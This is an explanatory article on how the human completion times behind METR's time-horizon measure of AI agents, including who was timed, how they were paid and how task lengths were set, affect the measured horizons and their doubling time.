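# How human baselines affect the measured time horizons of AI agents and their growth rate

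## How a time horizon is computed from human completion times

A time horizon expresses what an AI agent can do as a length of human working time. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI capabilities, developed the measure, which mainly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In 2023 the researcher Richard Ngo had suggested rating AI systems by the time people need for the same work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a measurement in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

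Human completion time is a useful scale because it applies to both easy and hard tests. A score of 60% on an easy benchmark is not directly comparable to 20% on a hard one, and models quickly saturate individual benchmarks. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans lets researchers plot GPT-2, a model from 2019, on the same chart as agents that write and debug whole programs.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, used as a measure of its difficulty. An agent that completes the task usually does so several times faster. An agent's success rate also varies among tasks at its 50% horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with running results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours,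 GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Where the tasks come from

METR's first task suite for time horizons, TH1, dates from March 2025 and has 170 tasks from three sources. The shortest 66 are the Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One asks which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and one of the files is named credentials.txt. METR wrote SWAA because the oldest models fail at everything longer. GPT-3 scored zero on all the other tasks, and GPT-2 could not attempt them because it can take in too little text at once, so METR gave it zeros. METR calls the people it times on tasks baseliners, and for SWAA they were its own employees. They worked in a web app made for exact timing, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds of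 overhead, too much for a two-second task.

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 97 tasks that take people from about one minute to 30 hours. They fall into 46 families of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. In a typical task, which takes people 56 minutes, the baseliner writes a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. HCAST's baseliners were outside professionals who worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents and tried to reach a target score, which a program in the task environment checked.

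The remaining seven tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended research problems in machine learning. In one, the baseliner gets a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, are in scrambled order, and tries to recover as much of the model's original performance as possible. These tasks have no natural finishing point, so METR did not time people to completion. Baseliners had eight hours to get the best score they could, and METR assigned every RE-Bench task a length of eight hours.

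Altogether TH1 rests on more than 800 baselines (a baseline is one timed human attempt) with a total of 2,529 hours. Of these, 558 were attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and 286 of them succeeded. The other 249 were attempts at SWAA tasks, where 236 succeeded. So people completed about 95% of their attempts at tasks of a few seconds and only about half of their attempts at the longer ones. Human baselines exist for 148 of 169 tasks, while for the other 21, all in HCAST, researchers estimated the duration. (The 169 does not quite match the suite's 170. Kwa and colleagues speak of six RE-Bench tasks in one place and seven elsewhere, which may be the reason.)

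### One length for each task

The calculation needs one human duration for each task, called the task length and written t. Where baselines exist, METR uses the geometric mean of only the successful ones. The geometric mean of n values is the nth root of their product. If one person needs one hour for a task and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits completion times because they are roughly log-normal, meaning that people differ by ratios more than by fixed amounts, and because very slow people raise it less than they raise the ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicted the success of AI models better than the ordinary average did.

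The 21 estimated lengths came from informal trial runs that had not followed the strict baseline conditions, and from the lengths of similar tasks. The later steps treat these estimates exactly like measured times. At this point, 2,529 hours of human work have been reduced to one number per task, and the later steps don't take into account how many people's times went into each number or how much those times varied.

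### The success curve

The AI agent then attempts the same tasks. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands and returns the results to it. METR ran each agent about eight times on each TH1 task (it later switched to six) and marked every run as a success or a failure. On HCAST tasks with graded scores, a run succeeds if it reaches the target score the human baseliners aimed for. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours on the task.

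The results for one agent form a cloud of points, with task length along one axis and success rate along the other. METR fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task of length t, and h and β are fitted for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula contains only the difference between two logarithms, p depends on the ratio of t to h. For a given β, the odds of success on a task twice as long as the horizon are the same whether the horizon is two minutes or two hours.

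OpenAI's model o1 had a 50% horizon of about 39 minutes on TH1. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is typically four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. A ratio of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86 with natural logarithms. If o1's curve had that slope, its predicted chance of success would be about 80% on a task of 8 minutes, 50% at 39 minutes, 28% at two hours and 10% at eight hours. An agent with a horizon well under an hour should therefore still occasionally finish a full day's task.

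Before the fit, METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so that a large family of near-identical tasks does not dominate. A family of four tasks then counts twice as much as a family of one, instead of four times as much.

Human completion times enter the formula only through t. Human performance also affects the pass marks, since better baseliners on RE-Bench would raise the score an agent has to reach. That would affect which runs count as successes, but not t.

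METR's method borrows its curve from item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised exams, but deliberately measures difficulty in a different way. Examiners usually infer how hard a question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR instead uses the logarithm of the human time, t, and never adjusts it for how the agents perform. The advantages are that the horizon comes out directly in minutes or hours and that one agent's horizon does not depend on which other agents METR tested. The disadvantage is that nothing in the method corrects an error in t. Human time does seem to be a fair guide to difficulty for AI. Averaged over models, the success rate falls steadily with the logarithm of human time, which accounts for roughly 80% of the variation. Still, tasks with the same human length can differ widely in difficulty for agents.

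### The trend line and its error bars

METR plots each model's log h against the date the developer announced the model and fits a straight line by ordinary least squares. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, so if the line rises by b per day, the horizon doubles every (log 2)/b days. On TH1 the doubling time was 207 days, or growth by a factor of about 3.4 a year. The first model in the series, GPT-2, had a horizon of two seconds, and the last, OpenAI's o3 from early 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is almost twelve doublings in about six years, a little faster than the fitted rate because o3 lies above the line.

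The confidence intervals come from a hierarchical bootstrap, which randomly samples task families, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and redoes the whole calculation on that sample. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval, which was 166 to 240 days for the doubling time. The bootstrap does not resample the baseliners, so the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human completion times t.

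Intervals for single models are much wider. In January 2026, METR re-estimated its horizons on an enlarged task suite, TH1.1, and put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. But these errors are largely shared across models. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI relative to how long they take humans, every model's horizon will be too long, and the slope of the trend line will change much less than its height. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the trend more than any one model's horizon.

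### Level and doubling time

The level of a time horizon is its absolute value, such as o1's 39 minutes. The doubling time is how long the horizon of the leading models takes to double, according to the fitted line, and the growth rate is its inverse. The level can change a lot while the doubling time barely changes. When METR required 80% reliability instead of 50%, the horizons shrank by a factor of four to six, while the doubling time went from 207 days to 204.

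Forecasts depend far more on the doubling time than on the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with the date at which an AI agent would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. That is about eight doublings from o1's 39 minutes, which would take about 4.8 years at an earlier estimate of 218 days per doubling. If o1's true horizon were only half as long, one more doubling would be needed and the date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later. The current horizon matters more for judging what an agent can do today, such as whether it could do a day's work without help.

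Time horizons and their growth rate are now harder to determine than they were in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. On the TH1.1 suite, the doubling time had been 89 days for models since 2024, compared with 196 days for the whole period since 2019. METR had warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable.

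A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong gives a first idea of how much uncertainty the human times add to the horizons and their doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have had stronger baseliners on the harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling time but that the available data could not test.

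## Which errors in human times shift the level and which change the doubling time

An error in human times changes the doubling time only if it varies with task length. If human times are off by a factor of two for short and long tasks alike, every time horizon shifts by a factor of two and the doubling time stays the same. An error of the same size that varies with task length can make recent progress look a quarter faster than it is.

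### How an error in task length reaches the horizon

Suppose a task really takes people a time t, but its measured length is t'. A simple formula can describe many possible errors:

t' = e^a · t^b

In logarithms, this is log t' = a + b · log t. The constant a multiplies every length by e^a. If b is 1, every measured length is wrong by that same factor. If b is above 1, long tasks come out too long compared with short ones, and if b is below 1, they come out too short.

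An agent's success depends on the task itself, and not on the number of minutes that METR has assigned to it. So its real success curve is p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where t is the true length and h the true horizon. Researchers fitting the curve have only t'. Since log t = (log t' − a) / b, the same curve written in terms of the measured length is

p = σ((β/b) · (a + b · log h − log t'))

This is still a logistic curve, with a slope of β/b instead of β. It reaches 50% where log t' equals a + b · log h, so the measured horizon is

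h' = e^a · h^b

The error in an agent's measured horizon is the same as the error in the measured length of tasks at that horizon. If tasks that really take two hours are measured at three hours, an agent with a true horizon of two hours will have a measured horizon of three.

If the true horizon doubles every T days, log h rises by log 2 in that time and log h' rises by b · log 2, so the measured doubling time is T' = T/b. The term a adds the same amount to log h' for every model, so it shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

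When b equals 1, a has no effect on the doubling time. If all the human times on METR's first suite, TH1, were twice as long as they should be, GPT-2's true horizon would be one second instead of two, and o3's would be 55 minutes instead of 110. The ratio between them would still be 3,300, or 11.7 doublings over the same six years.

### Constant and length-dependent errors in practice

Some of the choices behind METR's human times act roughly as constant factors. For example, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the 2025 time horizon paper, wrote in a January 2026 METR note that ordinary averages would raise task lengths by about 25% compared with geometric means, and that top engineers would be faster than METR's pool of professionals. Kwa thought that different conventions could change time horizons by more than a factor of 1.25 and that consistency mattered most. In the formula, a convention that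 has the same effect at every length changes a but not b.

Failed attempts may be similar. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if that whole spread were a difference between early and late models, it would be a factor of 1.15, or a fifth of a doubling.

Other errors do change with task length. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If this overhead were always five minutes, a 10-minute task would contain 5 minutes of work and an 8-hour task would contain 7 hours and 55 minutes. Between these two tasks, measured time doubles 5.6 times but working time doubles 6.6 times, so the measured horizons would understate growth over this range by about one doubling. Whether this is an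 error depends on what one wants to measure, since agents have to read the instructions too. The very short SWAA tasks don't have this problem, because their timer starts only after people have read the general instructions. The overhead therefore affects the middle of the range most, and it adds curvature to the trend line more than it changes the overall slope.

Counting only successful baselines may also distort the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues expect it to make the longest tasks look too short, because people often succeed at them less than half the time. That would push b below 1 and make measured progress too slow. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, time estimates are too low mainly for the easiest tasks, which has the opposite effect of making the doubling time too short.

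### The same twofold error over a wide and a narrow range

How far a length-dependent error changes the doubling time depends on the range of lengths over which it builds up. Suppose the horizon really goes through n doublings, and over that range the measured lengths drift by a factor E relative to the true ones. The measured horizon then goes through n + log₂E doublings, so

b = 1 + (log₂E) / n

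TH1's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, which is 13.3 doublings. If the shortest tasks' measured lengths are correct and the error grows steadily until the longest tasks' measured lengths are double their true lengths, the measured range has 14.3 doublings instead of 13.3. In that case b is 1.075, the measured growth rate is about 7.5% too high, and the true doubling time is about 223 days rather than TH1's 207. If the longest tasks' measured lengths were instead half their true lengths, the true doubling time would be about 191 days. Both values lie within the confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

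The figure of 10,000 approximates the range of horizons on TH1, which go from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a factor of about 8,700. TH1's tasks span a wider range, from one second to 30 hours, or about 100,000-fold, but the trend line is fitted to the horizons. Over the full series, a tenfold drift between the shortest and longest tasks would make the growth rate only 25% too high.

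If the whole twofold error arises between 30 minutes and 8 hours, tasks of up to 30 minutes have the right length, and tasks that really take 8 hours have a measured length of 16 hours. When the true horizon grows from 30 minutes to 8 hours, it doubles four times, but the measured horizon grows from 30 minutes to 16 hours and so doubles five times. If this takes 16 months, the true doubling time is 4 months and the measured one is 3.2 months. The measured growth rate is therefore 25% too high, more than three times the effect over the full range, because the one spurious doubling is added to only four real ones.

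The leading models did cross this range in about that time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), released in October 2024, had a horizon of 29 minutes on TH1. METR's (2026) analysis of its modelling assumptions gave 11 hours and 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. An error confined to this range would have a much smaller effect on the slope of a line fitted to all models since 2019, but it would bend the recent end of the series upwards, which a reader could easily mistake for an acceleration in AI progress.

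### Kwa's argument and Cunningham's objection

Kwa acknowledges in his note that some tasks have estimated lengths instead of human baselines, and that the tasks with baselines have few of them. He argues informally that this is acceptable, partly because random noise in the human times had little effect on the results. His other reason is that task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error correlated with task length would not change the doubling time much.

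The claim about random noise comes from a sensitivity analysis in the 2025 paper. Kwa and colleagues multiplied each task's length by a random factor, drawn from the spread they had observed between baseliners, and then estimated when AI agents would reach a time horizon of one month. They repeated this 10,000 times. Because these random errors are independent from task to task, much of the error averages out over the suite. But the analysis can't detect a bias that all the long tasks share.

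Kwa applies similar reasoning to short horizons, arguing that it doesn't matter much whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds because the slope comes out "pretty similar". Those values differ by a factor of six, or 2.6 doublings, in a series that covers about twelve doublings up to o3. If the slope depended only on the first and last model, it would change by about a fifth. The fit uses a dozen models, so the change would be smaller, though GPT-2 still has more influence than most because it is the earliest point. Kwa was mainly concerned with the long-run trend and its extrapolation to a one-month horizon, which he puts at 2030, rather than with any particular model's horizon.

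In the same note, Kwa reports an objection from his METR colleague Tom Cunningham, who points out that most of the longer tasks have no human baselines. If METR systematically overestimates or underestimates how long these tasks take people, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

The numbers support Cunningham's worry about the data. When METR (2026) moved from TH1 to TH1.1 in January, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with human baselines fell from six to five. The lengths of the other 26, about five in six, are therefore estimates. These estimates may share a bias, for instance if researchers overlook the same kinds of delay. Adding more estimated tasks would reduce random noise but not this bias.

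On TH1, METR found a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, compared with 196 days for the whole series. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 9 minutes on that suite and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes, five doublings apart. If the human times for tasks of around five hours were twice too long relative to those for 9-minute tasks, one of the five doublings would be an artefact, and the true doubling time would be about 136 days, still much shorter than 196 days. The human times for the five-hour tasks would have to be almost five times too long, relative to those for the 9-minute tasks, to remove the whole acceleration. If they were twice too short, there would have been six doublings, one about every 91 days. These figures are rough because they use only the first and last models, but they suggest that Cunningham's objection affects the size of the acceleration more than its existence.

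The direction of the bias is also uncertain. The filter for successful attempts should make long tasks look too short, but METR concluded from an analysis of its modelling assumptions that it had probably overestimated the length of most of the longest tasks, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Stronger baseliners on the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test, would also make long tasks look too short. If this bias grew to a factor of 2.3, the typical spread between people, it would hide 1.2 doublings. Over the 13.3 doublings of the full range, that would lower the measured growth rate by 9%. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, the models would have gone through 6.2 doublings instead of five, and the doubling time since 2024 would be about 88 days instead of 109.

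Even with accurate human times, some doublings would be harder for AI than others. The derivation above assumes that difficulty for AI agents rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption by fitting a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises almost linearly elsewhere. A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. On TH1, the leading models went from about 5 minutes with the first GPT-4 in 2023 to about 30 minutes in late 2024, so some of the growth in that period may have been easier to achieve. The flat region can't explain later growth, because horizons were already beyond it.

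### Errors that models share

The choice of tasks causes a further error in time horizons, and it is often larger than the error from human times. Models share much of it, because the same tasks are usually easy for all of them. Kwa and colleagues compared which tasks different models solved and found an average correlation of about 0.73. One can therefore split the error in each model's log horizon into two parts:

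log h' = log h + u + e

Here u is the error that all models share because they attempt the same tasks, and e is the error specific to one model. The slope of the trend line depends only on differences between models' log horizons, and u cancels in those differences. Like the constant a, u shifts the level of the line, so the slope is better known than any single horizon.

Errors cancel best between models of similar ability. GPT-3 solved 65% of the SWAA tasks and none of the longer ones, while OpenAI's o1 solved all the SWAA tasks and about half of HCAST. If the HCAST tasks were unusually easy for AI, o1's horizon would rise and GPT-3's would hardly change. All the models since GPT-4 would shift up together relative to the earliest ones, which would steepen the trend line. The effect is limited because the horizons span such a long range. Overestimating all the later models' horizons by a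 factor of two would mean only one extra doubling in about twelve.

METR's switch to TH1.1 shows how far errors are from cancelling among recent models. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new set of tasks and to random variation between runs, although it also revised the human time estimates for 26 tasks. The doubling time for the whole series stayed at 196 days, while the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR did not rerun the three oldest models and used their TH1 horizons in both series, which helps keep the long-term trend stable. Kwa accordingly claims only that the error bars for comparisons between models are a bit smaller than those for single horizons.

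### From errors in the level to errors in dates

A constant-factor error changes the date at which AI agents reach a given horizon. If every measured horizon is k times too long, the true date is later than the measured one by log₂k · T, where T is the doubling time. If every measured horizon is k times too short, the true date is earlier by the same amount. The table below gives the shift for two doubling times, 7 months for the long-run trend on TH1 and 3.6 months for TH1 models since 2024.

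| Error in every horizon | Doublings | Shift at 7 months per doubling | Shift at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25x (ordinary instead of geometric mean) | 0.3 | 2 months | 1 month |
| 2x | 1 | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 2.3x (typical spread between people) | 1.2 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10x | 3.3 | 23 months | 12 months |

Even a tenfold error in measured horizons changes when agents are projected to reach a given horizon by about two years on the long-run trend and one year on the faster recent one. Kwa and colleagues therefore expected that even if their measurements were off by a factor of 10, agents would be able to do a large share of software tasks lasting days or weeks in under a decade. Errors for single models are usually smaller. Kwa said he didn't know whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, a difference of about six months on the long-run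 trend and three on the recent one.

Errors in the doubling time shift forecast dates more than errors in the level because they affect every remaining doubling. In Kwa and colleagues' extrapolation from o1 to a one-month horizon, doubling the doubling time delays the date by 4.8 years, while halving the horizon delays it by only 0.6 years. With eight doublings to go, a twofold error in the level shifts the date as much as a 12.5% error in the doubling time. Correcting the error in the narrow case above, where a true doubling time of 4 months looked like 3.2, would delay the forecast date as much as correcting a fourfold overestimate of the level.

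Length-dependent errors also tend to grow beyond the range of the suite. In the wide case, the error reaches a factor of two over a 10,000-fold range of task lengths, starting from GPT-2's two-second horizon. If it kept growing at the same rate up to one working month (167 hours), the true horizon would be about 69 hours when the measured one reached 167. At TH1's measured doubling time of 207 days, the true horizon would reach one month about nine months after the measured one. TH1 and TH1.1 cannot be used to test whether the error would keep growing this way, because they contain no tasks longer than 30 hours.

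Errors in the doubling time matter less, relative to errors in the level, as agents get closer to a given horizon. From Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, a one-month horizon is only 3.8 doublings away instead of eight. If the true doubling time is 25% longer than measured, agents reach that horizon just under one doubling time later, about as much as a twofold error in the level would shift the date.

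## Who is timed: skill, familiarity and pay of the baseliners

Whom METR timed partly determines whether the human times are wrong by the same factor at every task length. That factor would vary with length, and so change the doubling time, if different kinds of people did the short and the long tasks, or if one group was slower than other professionals mainly at certain lengths.

### The contractors and their pay

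The baseliners for the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks were contractors who worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues put their average experience at about five years, with the software engineers having more than the others. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, asked them to work as quickly as possible, and recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating.

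In *Against the METR graph*, a critical article from January 2026, Nathan Witkin cites METR's paper on HCAST, which reports that METR recruited 140 people, primarily through its employees' professional networks, and that they made 563 attempts, or about four each. Witkin estimates that TH1 ended up with around three successful baselines per HCAST task, many of them by the same people. Cost was one reason for the small numbers. In the discussion under the online post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the 2025 paper's authors said that METR had already spent over $150,000 on baselining.

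The contractors earned $50 to $100 an hour and could earn two bonuses. Anyone who completed a task received half their hourly rate times the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest person also received their full hourly rate times that average. The table shows what these rules imply for someone who earns $80 an hour and attempts a task with an average time of two hours.

| Outcome | Time spent | Total pay | Pay per hour |
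|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds and is the fastest | 1.5 hours | $360 | $240 |
| Succeeds at average speed | 2 hours | $240 | $120 |
| Succeeds slowly | 4 hours | $400 | $100 |
| Gives up | 1 hour | $80 | $80 |

Witkin thinks this scheme made the human times too long. Only one person per task could win the speed bonus, so the average baseliner earned more by going slower, and in the table the slow success does earn the most. Kwa and colleagues write that the scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early so that they could move on to tasks with higher expected earnings. Both effects are possible, because someone with no other task available earns the most by working slowly, while someone with plenty of tasks to choose from earns the most per hour by finishing fast and dropping any that look hopeless.

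There is direct evidence only for the second effect, from recordings in which Kwa and colleagues saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their abilities. The way METR treats those failures affects its estimates of task length, but the hourly rate could also distort the times of successful attempts. At $80 an hour, taking 50% longer earns about $7 extra on a 10-minute task and $160 extra on a four-hour task. If people responded to that difference, the long tasks would look too long compared with the short ones, and measured progress would be too fast.

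The incentive to report long times was stronger for some tasks that no baseliner completed. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, a task contributor describes having to recruit a playtester for one such task. Both earned more the more hours the playtester reported, and METR based its estimate for the task mainly on those hours. The contributor trusted this playtester but not the payment arrangement.

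### Contractors and maintainers on the same issues

METR's baseliners started each task without knowing the project behind it. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (reported bugs or requested changes) from one of METR's own code repositories. Developers usually respond to an issue with a pull request, a proposed code change that the repository's maintainers review before merging. The issues were real work for METR's staff, and the models could not have seen them in training. The researchers split one issue in two because it contained unrelated pieces of work, which made six tasks.

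Kwa and colleagues recorded how long the maintainers took to resolve the issues, and they report contractor times for four of the six tasks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and o1 attempted all six, mostly five times each. Maintainers then scored each solution as they would a pull request, giving it 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial faults, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

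| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 1 | 235 min | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 min | 69 min (slight variant) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
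| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers. On Issue 1, where a data pipeline crashed because an output folder did not exist, a maintainer took 5 minutes and a contractor took 81. On Issue 8, which concerned how the bootstrap weights its samples, a maintainer took 20 minutes, while a contractor took 113 and produced a solution that still needed changes. Contractors often did not know the tools and methods in the codebase. Kwa and colleagues give "what is DVC?" as a typical question, referring to a program for managing data pipelines. The gap was smaller for reviewing code, where contractors took an average of 8 minutes to score a solution and maintainers took 3.5.

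Kwa and colleagues concluded that the agents' results fitted the contractors' times and not the maintainers'. The success curve allows a rough check. On TH1 the three models had horizons of about 9, 29 and 39 minutes, and a typical slope for the curve is 0.86. The figures below are averages over the four tasks that have both human times.

| Model | Success expected from maintainers' times | Success expected from contractors' times | Average review score |
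|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 76% | 28% | 0.36 |
| o1 | 80% | 33% | 0.43 |

Review scores give partial credit, so they are not quite success rates, but all three are much closer to the contractors' column. The agreement holds only on average. Contractors took similar times on the second part of Issue 9 (69 minutes) and on Issue 11 (93 minutes), yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) got full marks on every attempt at one and zero on every attempt at the other. Issue 11 only required simple comments in ten Python files and took a maintainer less than five minutes.

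Four pairs of times from one repository show that familiarity with a codebase can greatly affect how long a task takes. People's times typically differ by a factor of about 2.3, so gaps of 14 to 18 times on three of the four tasks are unlikely to be chance. The geometric mean of the four gaps is about 12, which would equal 3.6 doublings of the time horizon, or roughly two years of progress on the long-run trend. But four pairs can't give a correction factor for METR's suite. Kwa and colleagues designed the HCAST tasks to need little background knowledge, so the gap there should be smaller, though nobody knows by how much. The contractors' times also range only from 69 to 113 minutes, which is too narrow to measure how the gap changes with task length.

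The agents may also have struggled for different reasons than the contractors. Kwa and colleagues noticed that the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. Making a task longer for people also does not always make it harder for an agent. In a separate test, the researchers gave meaningless names to the files to be searched and made the question less specific. Human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. Under the original wording, o1 often searched for the exact name of a report, failed to find it and guessed.

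### Which human the horizon refers to

METR describes its two-hour tasks as work that a new hire or freelance contractor with little or no prior context could do in two hours. It warns that its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would need, since professionals know far more about the work they do every day. But Kwa and colleagues also note that their baseliners were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the task lengths too short for a typical engineer.

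The blogger tuesdaybornwhale, in *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, thinks METR should have gone further in response to the pull-request experiment. Most software development relies on knowledge of a particular codebase, so predicting when AI will automate programming jobs would require comparing agents with people who have that knowledge. Kwa and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing tasks that need little context. But tuesdaybornwhale thinks this removes an advantage people have in real work, and that a better suite would include the context and use baseliners familiar with it.

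This is a strong objection to reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of an experienced employee's work. It affects the growth rate only if familiarity saves a different proportion of the time on long tasks than on short ones. Much of the extra time that unfamiliar people need might be roughly fixed, like the time it takes to learn how a repository is organised. Contractors would then be slowest, relative to maintainers, on the shortest tasks. The pull requests fit this pattern. The maintainers' times rise fourfold, or two doublings, from the 5-minute tasks to Issue 8, while the contractors' times rise from an average of about 80 minutes to 113, which is half a doubling. An agent that progressed from the 5-minute tasks to ones like Issue 8 would therefore seem to have improved much less in contractor time than in maintainer time.

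If that pattern held across METR's suite, measured growth would be slower than growth in maintainer time. Annotators' time estimates for SWE-bench Verified, which assume some familiarity with the code, are also shorter than contractors' times mainly on the easiest tasks. For the pull requests, though, the pattern depends on a single 20-minute task. The contractor did not finish it properly, so 113 minutes is probably too short.

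### Different people and timers for the shortest tasks

The METR employees who provided the SWAA times attempted each multiple-choice question four times and each fill-in-the-blank question three times. They could select only one answer on multiple-choice questions, so they couldn't keep guessing until they were right. On fill-in-the-blank questions, they could keep trying until they succeeded or gave up. The timer started after the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer.

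The SWAA times should be short compared with the HCAST times, because the staff had relevant expertise and did not have to work in an unfamiliar computing environment. This makes measured progress too fast. If contractors would have taken twice as long as the staff, GPT-2's horizon would be about four seconds instead of two. There would then be 10.7 doublings from GPT-2 to o3 instead of 11.7, and the doubling time would be about 226 days instead of 207.

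The change of baseliners hardly affects the results for recent models, since almost all of them solve nearly every SWAA task. METR found in March 2026 that leaving out SWAA changed its time horizon results by less than 10%. The trend for models from 2023 to 2025 is based only on HCAST and RE-Bench, so it does not depend on the staff's times. Its doubling time was 172 days, which is shorter than the 207 days for the full series but within the margin of error. The exponential growth since GPT-4 is therefore not an artefact of combining times from two groups of people. The slope of the trend back to 2019 is less certain, because only SWAA gives usable horizons for models before GPT-4.

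### Time spent on instructions

In the 50 recordings that Kwa and colleagues watched, contractors on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent 25% to 75% of their time on the instructions. If only the work itself should count, the times for short HCAST tasks are therefore too long relative to those for long ones. Subtracting 25% from GPT-4o's 9-minute horizon, and the same number of minutes from Claude Opus 4.5's 289-minute horizon, would shorten the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to about 101. Subtracting 75% instead would shorten it to about 78 days.

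Over the whole series, this effect largely cancels out. SWAA's timer leaves out the general instructions and HCAST's includes them, so measured task lengths jump up between SWAA and HCAST tasks. The first GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes. If half of that was overhead, progress was 6.2 doublings instead of 7.2 from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and about 5.4 instead of 4.5 from GPT-4 to o3. This puts more of the growth in the later period, so overhead makes the recent acceleration look smaller than it was.

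The recordings also showed that contractors spent over 25% of their time reminding themselves how to do things such as port forwarding (sending network traffic from one port to another). Kwa and colleagues do not break this figure down by task length. If the share is about the same for short and long tasks, it raises every horizon by a third or more but does not change the doubling time.

### Stronger baseliners on harder tasks

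METR tried to give baseliners tasks that suited them, which could have put its best people on its hardest tasks. Baseliners could also decline tasks, and according to METR, some tasks have no human times because nobody chose to attempt them. A contractor who takes on a day-long task in an unfamiliar field is probably more confident, and perhaps more capable, than one who takes on a 15-minute script.

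This mechanism would make long tasks look too short and progress look too slow. Suppose the people who attempted 8-hour tasks were 1.5 times as fast, on the same work, as the people who attempted 15-minute tasks. The two lengths are five doublings apart, but the measured times would be only about 4.4 doublings apart. In the formula for length-dependent errors, b would be about 0.88, so a measured doubling time of 109 days would correspond to a true one of about 96 days.

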